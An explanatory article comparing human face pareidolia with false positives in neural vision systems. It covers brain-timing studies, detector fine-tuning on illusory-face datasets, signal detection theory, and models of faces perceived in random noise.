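# How neural vision systems detect faces and patterns in noise, and where their errors differ from human perception

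## What is pareidolia, and how can a machine have it?

Face pareidolia is the experience of seeing a face in something that has none. An electrical socket can look like a startled face, with holes for eyes and a mouth, and a cloud can seem to have a nose and a chin. The face-like arrangement is called an illusory face. Pareidolia in general covers any meaningful pattern that people find in a vague or random stimulus, such as animals in clouds or landscapes in stained walls, and faces are an especially common case. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) points out that early descriptions treated pareidolia as a symptom of psychosis, but that it is common among healthy people.

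Computer vision systems make errors that outwardly resemble human pareidolia. A neural network trained on a large collection of photographs will sometimes report a face, a person or some other object in an image where there isn't one. Such an error is called a false positive. Whether a network's false positives have much in common with human pareidolia is an empirical question, and answering it requires care about both what people experience and what a given network can output.

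### Who has it, and what it is like

Signs of pareidolia appear within the first year of life. In *Pareidolia in Infants*, Kato and Mugitani (2015) showed babies an outline containing four blobs in a diamond and started a pure tone halfway through. A face has one source of sound, the mouth, so a baby who takes the drawing for a face should look more at the lowest blob once the tone starts. Babies of 10 and 12 months did this, but 8-month-olds did not. Turning the drawing upside down removed the effect. The groups were small (14 to 16 infants each), and gaze is indirect evidence of what a baby perceives. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns within minutes of birth, according to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, but Kato and Mugitani think this is a different phenomenon because the newborn preference fades after about half a year.

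Rhesus monkeys look longer at photographs of objects in which people see faces. *Face pareidolia in the rhesus monkey* (2017) attributes this to a broadly tuned face-detection mechanism that humans share with other species. However, looking longer is weaker evidence of seeing a face than a verbal report. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) call the evidence from other species mixed and argue that the more recent work points to a purely human phenomenon.

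A person who sees a face in a socket still knows it is a socket, even though the face is vivid and hard to ignore. People also see the face as belonging to a particular kind of creature, usually not a human. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used 4,522 illusory faces from Faces in Things, a collection of annotated photographs. Annotators had labeled about a quarter of the faces as human-like and the rest as animals, cartoon characters, aliens or something else. So the human response has at least three parts that can vary separately: seeing a face, judging what kind of creature it belongs to (a frog, say), and recognizing the actual object (a handbag).

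### The first quarter of a second

The illusion might arise because a coarse face-detection mechanism responds immediately to certain arrangements of features, or because the brain first registers an ordinary object and only later reinterprets its parts as eyes and a mouth. These accounts predict different timing, and *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to decide between them.

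The study used 96 photographs: 32 of human faces, 32 of objects with an illusory face, and 32 of matched objects. Each matched object was the same type as one of the illusory-face objects and looked as similar to it as possible, but had no apparent face. Twenty online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. The averages were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for illusory faces and 0.70 for matched objects, so the illusion was strong in the illusory-face objects and nearly absent in the controls.

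Another 22 participants then viewed the pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity from moment to moment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participants judged only whether it tilted left or right, a task unrelated to faces. Wardle and colleagues trained a statistical decoder to tell the three categories apart from the sensor readings, and tested it on pictures left out of its training. By 130 milliseconds the decoder could separate every pair of categories. It separated illusory faces from matched objects best at about 160 milliseconds, which is also when its separation of human faces from objects first peaked. This timing fits the fast account much better than the slow one.

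A second peak, at about 260 milliseconds, appeared for human faces but not for illusory ones. By then the brain's response to a face-like object resembled its response to any other object. A companion experiment used functional MRI, which locates brain activity more precisely but times it less precisely. Two face-selective regions (regions that respond more to intact faces than to other objects or to scrambled faces) distinguished illusory faces from matched objects, but neighbouring regions that specialise in objects and scenes did not.

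A later reanalysis weakens the case that the brain first takes the socket for a face and then corrects itself. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, defined two idealised patterns of similarity, one in which illusory faces group with real faces and one in which they group with objects. They then measured how well each pattern matched the MEG data at every moment, holding the other constant. The face-like pattern peaked at 165 milliseconds with a correlation of 0.08, and the object-like pattern peaked at 255 milliseconds with a correlation of 0.20. The object-like pattern was the better match from 130 milliseconds onward, so even when the response to a socket with a face was most face-like, it was still mostly object-like. Wardle and colleagues had shown that this response was more face-like than the response to a plain socket. Both correlations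 are small, and their order and timing probably deserve more trust than their exact sizes.

Recordings from inside the brain also suggest that real and illusory faces share neural machinery. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues showed pictures to 44 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The pictures appeared six times a second, and every sixth one was a face or a face-like object, so any selective response would recur once a second. Of the recording sites that responded selectively to face-like objects, 89% also responded selectively to human faces. The response to face-like objects was much weaker but began equally early, which counts against the idea that higher brain regions impose the face afterwards.

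None of this explains why the illusion lasts. Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that people still see the face in the socket long after the measured response has come to resemble the response to an ordinary object.

### What a network can report

Many vision networks are convolutional networks (CNNs), and the way they work shows how they could find a face where there is none. To a CNN, an image is a grid of brightness values. The network has a set of small filters, each a grid of, say, three by three weights. It lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds the nine products, then moves the filter along and repeats. The result is a map of how well each spot in the image matches the filter. Suppose a filter's left column holds −1s, its middle column 0s and its right column 1s. The sum is 3 on a patch that is black (0) on the left and white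 (1) on the right, and 0 on an even grey patch, so this filter responds to a vertical edge. Small filters suit images because nearby pixels are usually related, as the *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes.

Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Units in early layers respond to edges, and units in later ones to combinations of edges, then to textures, parts and whole objects. The network learns these filters during training rather than having them written by hand. A program compares the network's output with the correct answer for each image and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, many millions of times.

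A filter computes a number for every patch of an image, including a patch of random specks that happens to run from dark to light, so noise can in principle activate any unit in the network. What a network treats as a face depends on its training images and its task, both of which can differ from what a human infant sees and learns to do.

Different kinds of systems use those activations differently. A face detector draws boxes around possible faces and gives each a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold set by the user. A false positive is a remaining box with no face inside. Often no boxes remain, and the detector returns nothing. Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace, a strong detector trained on human faces, and found it "largely silent" on pictures full of illusory faces.

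A classifier must assign the whole image to one category from a fixed list, usually by converting its scores into percentages that add up to 100 and picking the largest. Unless the list includes "none of these", every image gets a label, even television static. This format alone guarantees some false positives, which are labels for things the image does not contain. The list also limits which errors are possible, because a classifier with no face category cannot label a socket as a face, however much it looks like one.

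Vision-language models relate images to text, and they come in two kinds. CLIP scores how well an image fits each of several captions, so it is in effect a classifier whose categories the user writes. Generative models such as LLaVA-1.5 take an image and a question and answer in words. In both kinds, a false positive is a caption or answer that affirms something absent from the image, and the wording of the question can contribute to it.

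Chen and colleagues' tests of several systems on the same illusory faces show how much the format matters. RetinaFace detected a face in about 1% of them. The generative models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other, with the first four described as kinds of face. They chose "human" for roughly half of the faces that people had seen as something else. This fiftyfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much more pareidolia the generative models have, because the two kinds of system were given different tasks.

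Whether a detection counts as "false" depends on the detector's job. A box around the front of a car is an error if the job is to find people, but a success if the job is to match human perception. Hamilton and colleagues score detectors by the second standard, with illusory faces as the targets, while most engineers would use the first.

Researchers can't ask a detector what an electrical socket looks like to it, but they can check whether it reports a face. They can also check whether a face-like object produces internal activity closer to that for real faces than a matched object does, which is the test Wardle and colleagues applied to brains. A full counterpart of the human experience would also require the detector to keep recognizing the socket as a socket. A detector that outputs only face boxes cannot express that recognition, even if its inner layers encode it.

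### More false faces need not mean worse vision

An observer who reports a face in half of all faceless images may not have worse eyes than one who reports a face in about one in six. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions under uncertainty, explains why.

The theory assumes that every image produces some amount of internal evidence for a face. The amount varies from image to image and from moment to moment. Images with faces produce more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so some faceless images produce more evidence than some faces do. The observer says "face" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Performance therefore depends on two separate things: how far apart the curves lie, and where the criterion sits. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). In terms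 of measurable rates,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a correct "face", a false alarm is a false positive, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a worked example about memory for faces that applies directly here. One person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is about 2. A second person has 98% hits and 50% false alarms, which give z values of about 2 and 0, so d′ is again about 2. The two people differ only in their criterion, which is one standard deviation lower for the second. The second person raises three times as many false alarms and has lower plain accuracy (74% against 84%), but tells the two kinds of item apart equally well.

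A low criterion can be sensible. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* describes two equally skilled radiologists reading the same scan. The one who fears a missed tumour more than a needless biopsy says "yes" more readily. In the face example, with d′ at 2 and faces present half the time, the lower criterion minimises expected loss if a miss is e², or about 7.4, times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems reasonable for an animal that must notice a watching predator.

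Wardle and colleagues conclude that human face detection "privileges sensitivity over selectivity", meaning that it catches nearly every face but also produces extra false alarms. In signal detection terms, this describes a low criterion. It does not imply a high d′, which is also called sensitivity.

A face detector's criterion is its confidence threshold, and lowering it isn't enough to produce human-like pareidolia. When Hamilton and colleagues lowered the threshold, their detector still did badly on illusory faces. The evidence that detectors and people draw from an image must therefore also differ.

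An experiment that shows only illusory faces cannot measure d′, because d′ needs both rates. Chen and colleagues ran YOLOv8, a general object detector, on a set of face-like regions and on background crops from the same photographs. It reported a person in 6.5% of the face-like regions and 6.25% of the background crops, which gives a d′ of about 0.02. The illusory faces therefore had almost no effect on how often it reported a person, although the 6.5% rate alone could have been mistaken for modest pareidolia.

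### Three questions that need separate answers

Asking whether a machine has pareidolia can mean asking three different things: whether it responds to illusory faces at all, whether it responds to the face-like arrangement of features, and whether it errs on the same images as people. A "yes" to one is weak evidence about the others, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

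Face-selective neurons in monkeys can respond to illusory faces even when the parts are rearranged. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from the visual cortex of eight macaques while showing them 100 illusory-face pictures and 100 matched controls. Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces. The researchers then cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which destroyed the configural information (how the parts are arranged) but left most of the parts whole. The sites still preferred the illusory-face pictures, mainly because of the quarters that held the "eyes", which on their own are just knobs and holes. Human raters found the faces much harder to see after the shuffle. Across 200 pictures, human ratings of how face-like each one looked explained at most about 2% of the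 variation in the face-selective sites' responses. The first comparison alone would have suggested that these cells have something close to human pareidolia.

Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. If a person and a network each report a face in 20 of the same 100 pictures of faceless objects, their error rates are identical, but they may have erred on different pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would still share about four by chance (20% of 20). If they share 18, some common feature of those pictures is probably misleading both. If they share none, whatever misleads one seems to make the other less likely to report a face.

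## Do networks see faces in everyday objects?

Face detectors trained on human faces mostly don't detect faces in everyday objects. They can learn to do so from examples of these illusory faces, and extra training on animal faces partly teaches them to do so without such examples. The animal-face result has drawn the most attention because it seems relevant to why people see faces in objects. Separate studies comparing networks' internal activity with human brain recordings are less clear about which kind of training matters.

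### Five thousand photographs and one annotator

Earlier studies of pareidolia typically used 20 to 30 pictures, according to *AI pareidolia*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that led the work on Faces in Things. Hamilton and colleagues wanted a set large enough to train and test a detector. They used CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, with phrases such as "pareidolia", "accidental faces" and "looks like a face". This gave them about 20,000 candidates. Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, then worked through the candidates by herself until she had about five thousand pictures with an illusory face. The researchers checked her labels for errors and excluded pictures that contained real human or animal faces.

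For each picture, the annotator drew a box around the face and recorded how hard the face was to spot, what it most resembled, what emotion and gender it seemed to have, and whether it was accidental or designed. The researchers used 70% of the pictures for training and 30% for testing.

The search method probably favours striking examples, since a picture had to match a caption about faces before the annotator saw it. She also judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental, so roughly half of the collection seems to be things that somebody made to look like a face. A detector that finds one of those is arguably recognising a depiction, which is different from seeing a face in a stain.

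Faces in Things also lacks matched objects like those Wardle and colleagues used, such as a similar handbag with no face. A detector that puts boxes everywhere will score lower for boxes on the background, but the dataset doesn't test whether a detector responds more strongly to a handbag with a face than to a plain one.

### How well detectors do

Hamilton and colleagues scored their detectors by average precision (AP). To compute it, a program ranks all of a detector's boxes from most to least confident. At each box that matches a face not already found, the program calculates the share of boxes so far that were right. AP is essentially the average of these shares over all the faces in the test, counting zero for each face the detector misses. Suppose a test has two faces and the detector's boxes, in order, are right, wrong and right. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so AP is about 83%. If the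 detector had stopped after its first box, AP would be 50%. Because AP covers every confidence threshold, a low score can't be the result of setting the threshold too high.

The detector was RetinaFace, in two versions that differed in their backbone, the part that turns the image into feature maps. One used MobileNet, a small network, and the other used the larger ResNet50. Both had already been trained to detect human faces using WIDER FACE, a standard collection of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 labelled faces.

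Hamilton and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each, which means that they continued the training on new pictures. They ran ten passes and replaced 90% of the usual human-face pictures with pictures from the new set. The remaining 10% were there to keep the network from forgetting what it knew. A control copy got the same treatment with more human faces from WIDER FACE, in case the extra training made a difference by itself. These are the AP scores on the illusory faces:

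| Extra training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

In the first two rows, a detector of human faces responds little to illusory ones. The larger network does worse than the smaller one in every row, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the problem.

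Chen and colleagues found that another version of RetinaFace detected about 1% of illusory faces. This is lower than the AP scores might suggest, partly because AP gives some credit for low-confidence boxes, while they counted only the boxes the software returned. Their detector responded to 2.5% of the illusory faces that looked human to the annotator and 0.7% of the others, so the few it detects are mostly faces that resemble its training data.

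Training on illusory faces improves detectors' scores a great deal, but they still reach only about 36%. Hamilton and colleagues didn't measure how well a person would score, so it's unclear how poor that result is. A detector is penalized for boxing a face the annotator overlooked, and a second person would be too. The scores therefore show how closely detectors match one person's labels, not how they compare with people in general.

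### Do animal faces close half the gap?

The animal pictures came from AnimalWeb, a set of 22,451 faces from 334 species. Hamilton and colleagues write that adding them roughly doubled the detectors' ability to find illusory faces, "closing around half of the gap" between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces.

The paper's table supports this for only one backbone. With ResNet50, AP rose from 3.6% in the control to 15.4% with animal faces and 27.1% with illusory faces, so animal faces closed 11.8 of the 23.5 points, or 50% of the gap. With MobileNet, AP rose from 9.8% to 16.7% with animal faces and 33.9% with illusory faces, so animal faces closed 6.9 of the 24.1 points, or 29%. "Doubled" doesn't fit either backbone well, since animal faces multiplied AP by 4.3 with ResNet50 and by 1.7 with MobileNet. The claim also accompanies a chart that, by the paper's stated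 convention, shows the MobileNet results, where the effect was weaker.

Animal faces provided between 30% and 50% of the benefit that illusory faces did. That is still a large effect for pictures that contain no illusory faces, and nothing else Hamilton and colleagues tried helped nearly as much. They corrupted the human-face pictures with blur, noise, fog and other distortions to test whether pareidolia came from learning to cope with poor images. They also tried Sobel filtering, which keeps the edges in an image and removes much of the texture. A few of these changes helped slightly, but most did nothing.

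Training on illusory faces, in turn, improved the detection of animal faces more than any other intervention did. In a detector fine-tuned on both animal and illusory faces, the two produced similar internal activity, while human faces produced different activity. A network that classified faces as well as detecting them confused animal and illusory faces with each other more often than it confused either with human faces.

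The detector might have learned about animals in particular from the animal pictures, or it might have learned that faces come in many shapes and colours. In the second case, cartoons or carved masks could help as much. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the animal pictures were the only new kind of real face in it. The control used human faces that the detector had already seen, so it shows only that more training alone isn't enough.

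The layout of the pictures could also contribute to the gain. WIDER FACE averages about twelve faces per photograph, and a detector trained on it might benefit from further training on any set in which one face fills much of the frame. If the gain comes from the animals themselves, it should be largest for illusory faces that look like animals, which make up about a quarter of the collection. The overall scores don't show whether it is.

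### From a detector to a tiger

Hamilton and colleagues connect their result to evolution. Our ancestors needed to notice predators watching them and to tell where their prey was looking. Animal faces vary far more than human faces, so a visual system that detects them all has to accept a wide range of patterns, and will also mistake some sockets and handbags for faces. On this account, pareidolia is a side effect of looking out for animals. Hamilton told MIT CSAIL that it might come from "quickly spotting a lurking tiger" rather than from human social behaviour.

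The experiment supports one step of this argument by showing that a system can acquire a good deal of pareidolia from real animal faces alone, without any special mechanism for illusory ones. The same experiment could not be done on people. As Hamilton pointed out in *Faces everywhere* (2024), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, experimenters can easily remove animals from a training set but cannot find a person who has never seen an animal.

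The remaining steps need other evidence. Fine-tuning is a form of learning, and it is more like an individual's learning than a species' evolution over a million years. Kato and Mugitani found signs of pareidolia in babies as young as ten months. A baby that age has probably never seen a real tiger but may well have seen pets, toys and picture books. So even if animal faces do play a role in human pareidolia, people might learn them in childhood.

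The experiment also doesn't favor predators over social life as the cause. Comparing the two would require training a detector on a social task, such as reading emotions, and checking whether its pareidolia increased. The study didn't train any detector on such a task.

Two outside researchers had reservations. Greg Borenstein, a graduate of the MIT Media Lab, told The Tech that algorithms show pareidolia because of how people train them, and that each algorithm will show it differently. The table partly supports this, since two backbones trained on the same pictures gained quite different amounts from animal faces. Pietro Perona, an electrical engineer at Caltech, told MIT CSAIL that learning from examples, including animal faces, goes "only half-way to explaining the phenomenon". Perona suspects the rest involves how human vision generalises beyond its training.

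If pareidolia is an old adaptation, or a by-product of one, other primates should have it too. Hamilton and colleagues cite the finding that rhesus monkeys look longer at face-like objects. Other results fit this idea less easily. Tomonaga (2025), in *I've just seen a face*, reviews experiments in which chimpanzees searched for a face-like object among ordinary ones. They succeeded, but did worse when the experimenters misaligned the object's parts, which broke up the face. Misaligning pictures of fruit had no such effect.

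Although that looks like pareidolia, the same chimpanzees could not match real faces to face-like objects, or the reverse. Capuchin and rhesus monkeys that had learned to discriminate real faces also did not transfer the skill to face-like objects. These animals may respond to the arrangement of a face without treating it as a face. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues, who interpret the recent evidence as suggesting that pareidolia is unique to humans, would presumably not call this pareidolia.

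### Five networks with one architecture

Gupta and Dobs also asked what kind of training produces pareidolia, but they looked at activity inside networks instead of counting boxes. They hypothesized that pareidolia results from having to tell individual people's faces apart and sort objects into categories at the same time. They used five networks with the same architecture (VGG16, a standard CNN). The training pictures showed 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. The networks differed in which of these pictures they received and how finely they had to label them. A network that "detects" faces, for example, puts all 1,714 people under the single label "face". None of the five trained on a set of illusory faces.

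Gupta and Dobs compared each network with the MEG recordings of Wardle and colleagues. No unit in a network corresponds to any particular sensor on a person's head, so matching them up one by one isn't possible. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing relationships between pictures:

1. Show the network all 96 pictures from the MEG study and record the activity of every unit in one layer.
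2. For each pair of pictures, correlate the two patterns of activity and subtract the result from 1. This gives a dissimilarity, which is 0 if the two patterns are the same. With 96 pictures there are 4,560 pairs.
3. Do the same with the sensor readings from the brain at one moment.
4. Correlate the two lists of 4,560 dissimilarities by rank.

A high correlation means that the network and the brain treat the same pictures as alike and the same pictures as different. If each responds similarly to a handbag with a face and a plain handbag, but very differently to a real face, they agree on those three pictures even if their activity differs in detail. Gupta and Dobs used the last layer before the output and repeated the comparison for every 5 milliseconds of the recording. The table gives each network's highest correlation and a measure of how much it relied on the "eyes" of illusory faces.

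| Training task | Peak correlation with brain | Share of "eye" area favouring the answer "face" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify faces and categorise objects (dual-task) | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Categorise objects | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Identify faces | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Identify faces and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The three networks that learned object categories matched brain responses better than the two that did not. Learning to identify faces did not improve the match, which goes against the hypothesis, as Gupta and Dobs acknowledge. All of the correlations are weak, and squaring them gives about 2% of shared variance for the best network and 0.5% for the worst. MEG recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would have a correlation well below 1, but these networks clearly fail to capture much of the brain's response.

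Much of the fit may also be unrelated to pareidolia. The correlation covers all 96 pictures, including pairs of real faces and pairs of plain objects. It peaked at 240 to 245 milliseconds in every network, close to the time when the brain's response to an illusory face is most like its response to an object. Gupta and Dobs therefore calculated how much variance was shared by the brain, the network and an idealised pattern in which illusory faces group with real ones. The shared variance was highest for the dual-task network, at 0.0021, compared with 0.0018 for the network trained only on object categories. With one network for each kind of training, a difference that small could easily come from the random starting weights.

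The network that learned only to identify people never represented illusory faces much like real ones. Its correlation with the face-like pattern peaked at 0.12 in the second layer and then declined. The correlation rose to 0.31 in the network that learned only object categories, which never had to recognise a face, although many of its training pictures happened to contain faces. It reached 0.25 in the dual-task network.

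This helps explain RetinaFace's results, because a network trained only on human faces can learn to separate them sharply from everything else, including a face-like socket. The comparison is loose, since RetinaFace learned to find faces rather than identify them. But both studies suggest that a narrow training set produces little pareidolia and that broadening it increases the effect.

Gupta and Dobs still consider the dual-task network the most human-like. From its fifth layer onward, illusory faces were closer to objects than to faces, though their resemblance to faces also kept growing. In the brain recordings, illusory faces also resembled both objects and faces, but the resemblance to objects was stronger by a much wider margin than in the network.

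One of Gupta and Dobs's control analyses is a bigger problem for the whole comparison than the main text suggests. The 96 pictures differ in brightness and contrast. When Gupta and Dobs equalized these, the similarity between illusory and real faces fell substantially in all five networks, while the similarity between illusory faces and objects persisted. Some of the networks' apparent response to faces was probably a response to brightness and contrast.

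### Eyes, mouths and arrangement

The best evidence for the dual-task network comes from occlusion maps, which show what part of a picture an answer depends on. Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new output with two options, "face" and "object", and trained it on 1,000 pictures of each. They then covered one small patch of an illusory-face picture at a time and recorded how the "face" score changed. An area favours "face" if covering it lowers that score. With only two possible answers, a share of about one half means that an area favours neither.

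In the dual-task network, 72% of the "eye" area favoured "face", compared with 42% to 52% in the other four networks, so only the dual-task network relied on the eyes. But four of the five networks relied on the mouth. The share of the mouth area that favoured "face" was 67% in the dual-task network and 63% to 65% in three of the others. Only the network trained purely to identify faces ignored the mouth. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that only the dual-task network used face-like features.

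Gupta and Dobs think that relying on the eyes makes a network human-like, because earlier behavioural work had found the eyes to be the most important feature for people looking at illusory faces. But human ratings collected by Sharma and colleagues suggest that eyes are far from enough for people to see a face. People rated how easily they could see a face in 34 illusory-face pictures, and the average was 7.23 out of 10. The same pictures averaged 1.84 with their quarters shuffled, and the quarters containing the "eyes" averaged only 1.1 when shown alone. Among people who said they never mentally reassembled the shuffled pictures, the shuffled faces scored about the same as ordinary objects.

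In the macaques' face-selective sites, by contrast, the "eye" quarters alone preserved more than 70% of the preference for illusory faces, compared with about 15% in human ratings. A network that relies on the eyes could therefore be responding to eyes above a mouth, as people do, or to round dark things anywhere in the picture, as the macaque cells do. Covering one patch at a time can't distinguish the two, so running the shuffled pictures through the five networks would be a better test.

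*Human-like pareidolia* is thus a strong description of what the dual-task network has. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a later paper about animals in clouds, accepts the description and credits Gupta and Dobs with demonstrating that networks trained on both tasks can develop it. Gupta and Dobs's measurements support the narrower conclusion that training on object categories makes a network represent illusory faces more like real ones, and that adding face identification shifts its attention to the eyes. The finding about the eyes is based on 32 pictures and a single network.

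### Do people and detectors agree on the pictures?

Every score on Faces in Things depends on one person's judgement of where the faces are, and people often disagree. In *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, a poster at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, Villani and Maiello (2026) compared the annotator's labels with other observers' judgements. They chose 25 pictures that she had marked easy, 25 medium and 25 hard, and added 25 control images from elsewhere. Seven people looked for a face in each picture, marked where it was, and rated how face-like it seemed.

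The observers' responses matched her difficulty labels. They found fewer of the harder faces, took longer and gave lower ratings. Two observers' ratings of individual pictures correlated at 0.70 on average, so one observer's ratings predict about half of the variance in another's. The correlation may be lower for the whole collection, where about 60% of the faces are easy. Villani and Maiello took equal numbers from each difficulty level, and a wider spread of difficulty raises the correlation.

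The observers also differed from one another consistently. People who gave high ratings to one half of the pictures also gave high ratings to the other half, with a correlation of 0.95. This could mean that some people see illusory faces more vividly, or that they have a lower criterion for giving a high rating. False alarms on the control images could help reveal a lower criterion.

Villani and Maiello fine-tuned two RetinaFace detectors, one with each backbone, on the training part of Faces in Things and gave them the same task. The detectors' confidence also fell from easy to hard pictures. Since both had learned from the annotator's boxes, they might have learned her particular judgment of what looks like a face.

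The untuned RetinaFace that Chen and colleagues ran had no such exposure, but it showed the same trend. It detected a face in 1.5% of the easy regions, 0.9% of the medium ones and 0.2% of the hard ones. The last figure comes from only two detections in 813 regions, so the exact ratio means little. YOLOv8's detections of people were almost unrelated to the illusory faces, and they did not decline with difficulty.

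So face detectors also do better, on average, on the pictures that people find easy. This is weaker than error consistency, because people and detectors could still miss different pictures at each level. Villani and Maiello suggest that fine-tuned detectors could measure pareidolia at scale, so researchers wouldn't have to recruit people to rate every new image. To do this, a detector's confidence should predict a person's ratings of individual pictures about as well as another person's ratings do, which on their test set means a correlation of around 0.70.

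## What do people and networks find in random noise?

People who look for faces in random noise report them in a third or more of the images, although the experimenter has put none there. Noise is useful for studying pareidolia because the experimenter knows the value of every pixel. In a photograph of a handbag, the "eyes" may be a pair of clasps that obviously resemble eyes. A face in noise is a chance pattern of pixels, and after enough trials a researcher can calculate which patterns an observer responds to. The same calculation works on a network, but the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

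### Looking for a face that isn't there

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people white noise, in which each pixel's brightness is random and independent of the others. In one experiment the observers looked for a letter S, and in another for a smile. According to *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* (2013), the noise in the smile experiment lay over a face with no mouth, so the image contained a face but no smile. The observers "firmly believed" that they saw the S and the smile.

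*Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of experiment. The experimenter tells participants that half of the images contain a face, well hidden in the noise. In the paper's example, each image is a grid of 32 by 43 pixels, and participants answer "face" or "no face" to each one. None of the images contains a face, so participants can only compare the noise with their own idea of one.

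In *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), Liu and colleagues gave volunteers a similar task in a brain scanner. The volunteers (20, according to National Geographic) first practised on images with easily visible faces, which became harder to see until the images were pure noise. They then viewed hundreds of pure-noise images and reported a face in 34.23% of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. In a 2012 study by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, described by Discover, five people each viewed more than 10,000 noise images and reported a face in 44% of them.

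These rates are not good measures of how often people see faces in noise. The images contain no real faces, so d′ cannot be calculated, and the instructions lower the criterion for answering "face". A participant who sees no faces but believes that half the images contain one might reasonably answer "face" half the time.

*Illusory face detection in pure noise images* (2019) describes a scanning study of nine people who looked for faces in pure noise. Face-selective brain areas were clearly active in only four of them, and the paper suggests that the other five may have given the answers they thought were expected. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (2020) also found large differences between people and raises the same worry about pressure to say "face".

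Agreement between observers would be more convincing, but a single example is weak evidence because it can arise by chance. In *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* (2019), seven people judged 402 noise images, and the paper shows one that six of them called a face. If each person had answered "face" at random a third of the time, about three of the 402 images would still have received six or more "face" answers.

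### Why moderately complex noise looks most like a face

How often noise resembles a face depends on how coarse or fine the noise is. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. Noise made only of broad waves looks like a few soft blobs, while noise with plenty of fine waves looks like television static. Hamilton and colleagues proposed two mathematical models of pareidolia in noise, and both predict that faces are most common somewhere between these extremes.

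Their simpler model compares the noise with a template of a face. It describes both as mixtures of the same basic patterns, where a face needs an amount aᵢ of pattern i. The noise contains a random amount of that pattern, with mean zero and variance σᵢ². The observer tolerates some mismatch, with variance γᵢ². The probability density of a match on that pattern is then

P(aᵢ) = exp(−aᵢ² / 2(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)) / √(2π(σᵢ² + γᵢ²)).

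This value is largest when σᵢ² + γᵢ² equals aᵢ², so the noise should contain about as much of each pattern as a face does, allowing for the observer's tolerance. If a face contains less of a pattern than the tolerance, the best noise contains none of it. Hamilton and colleagues use a template that is strong in broad waves and weak in fine ones, so fine waves in the noise mostly make the match worse. The model multiplies the values for all the patterns together. Noise works poorly if it has too few patterns to produce a good face, or so many that it has to match the face in too many ways at once.

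Matching an image to a template pixel by pixel is a crude account of vision, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge. Their other model uses features instead. A face has four regions, for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. The noise scatters features of these four kinds at random, and each kind occurs λ times per region on average. A low λ means sparse noise and a high λ means cluttered noise. The number of features of one kind in a region follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate:

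P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

The probability of exactly one feature of a given kind is therefore λe^(−λ), and the probability of none is e^(−λ). To pass, a region needs exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. Since the model treats the kinds as independent, the probabilities multiply:

λe^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = λe^(−4λ)

All four regions have to pass, so the probability of a face is

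P = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ).

(The general formula printed in the paper leaves out one factor of e^(−λ) per region, but its four-region version is correct.) The factor λ⁴ grows as the noise gets more cluttered, because the right features become more common. The factor e^(−16λ) shrinks, because wrong and surplus features become more common too. The product of the two is largest where the slope of its logarithm, 4 ln λ − 16λ, is zero. That slope is 4/λ − 16, so the best λ is 0.25.

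The probability of a face peaks at about 7 in 100,000 when λ = 0.25. At that density, the four kinds of feature give each region one feature on average, which is the number a face needs per region. At λ = 0.05 the probability is about 3 in a million, because the features are usually missing. At λ = 1 it is about 1 in 10 million, because nearly every region contains a feature that doesn't belong there.

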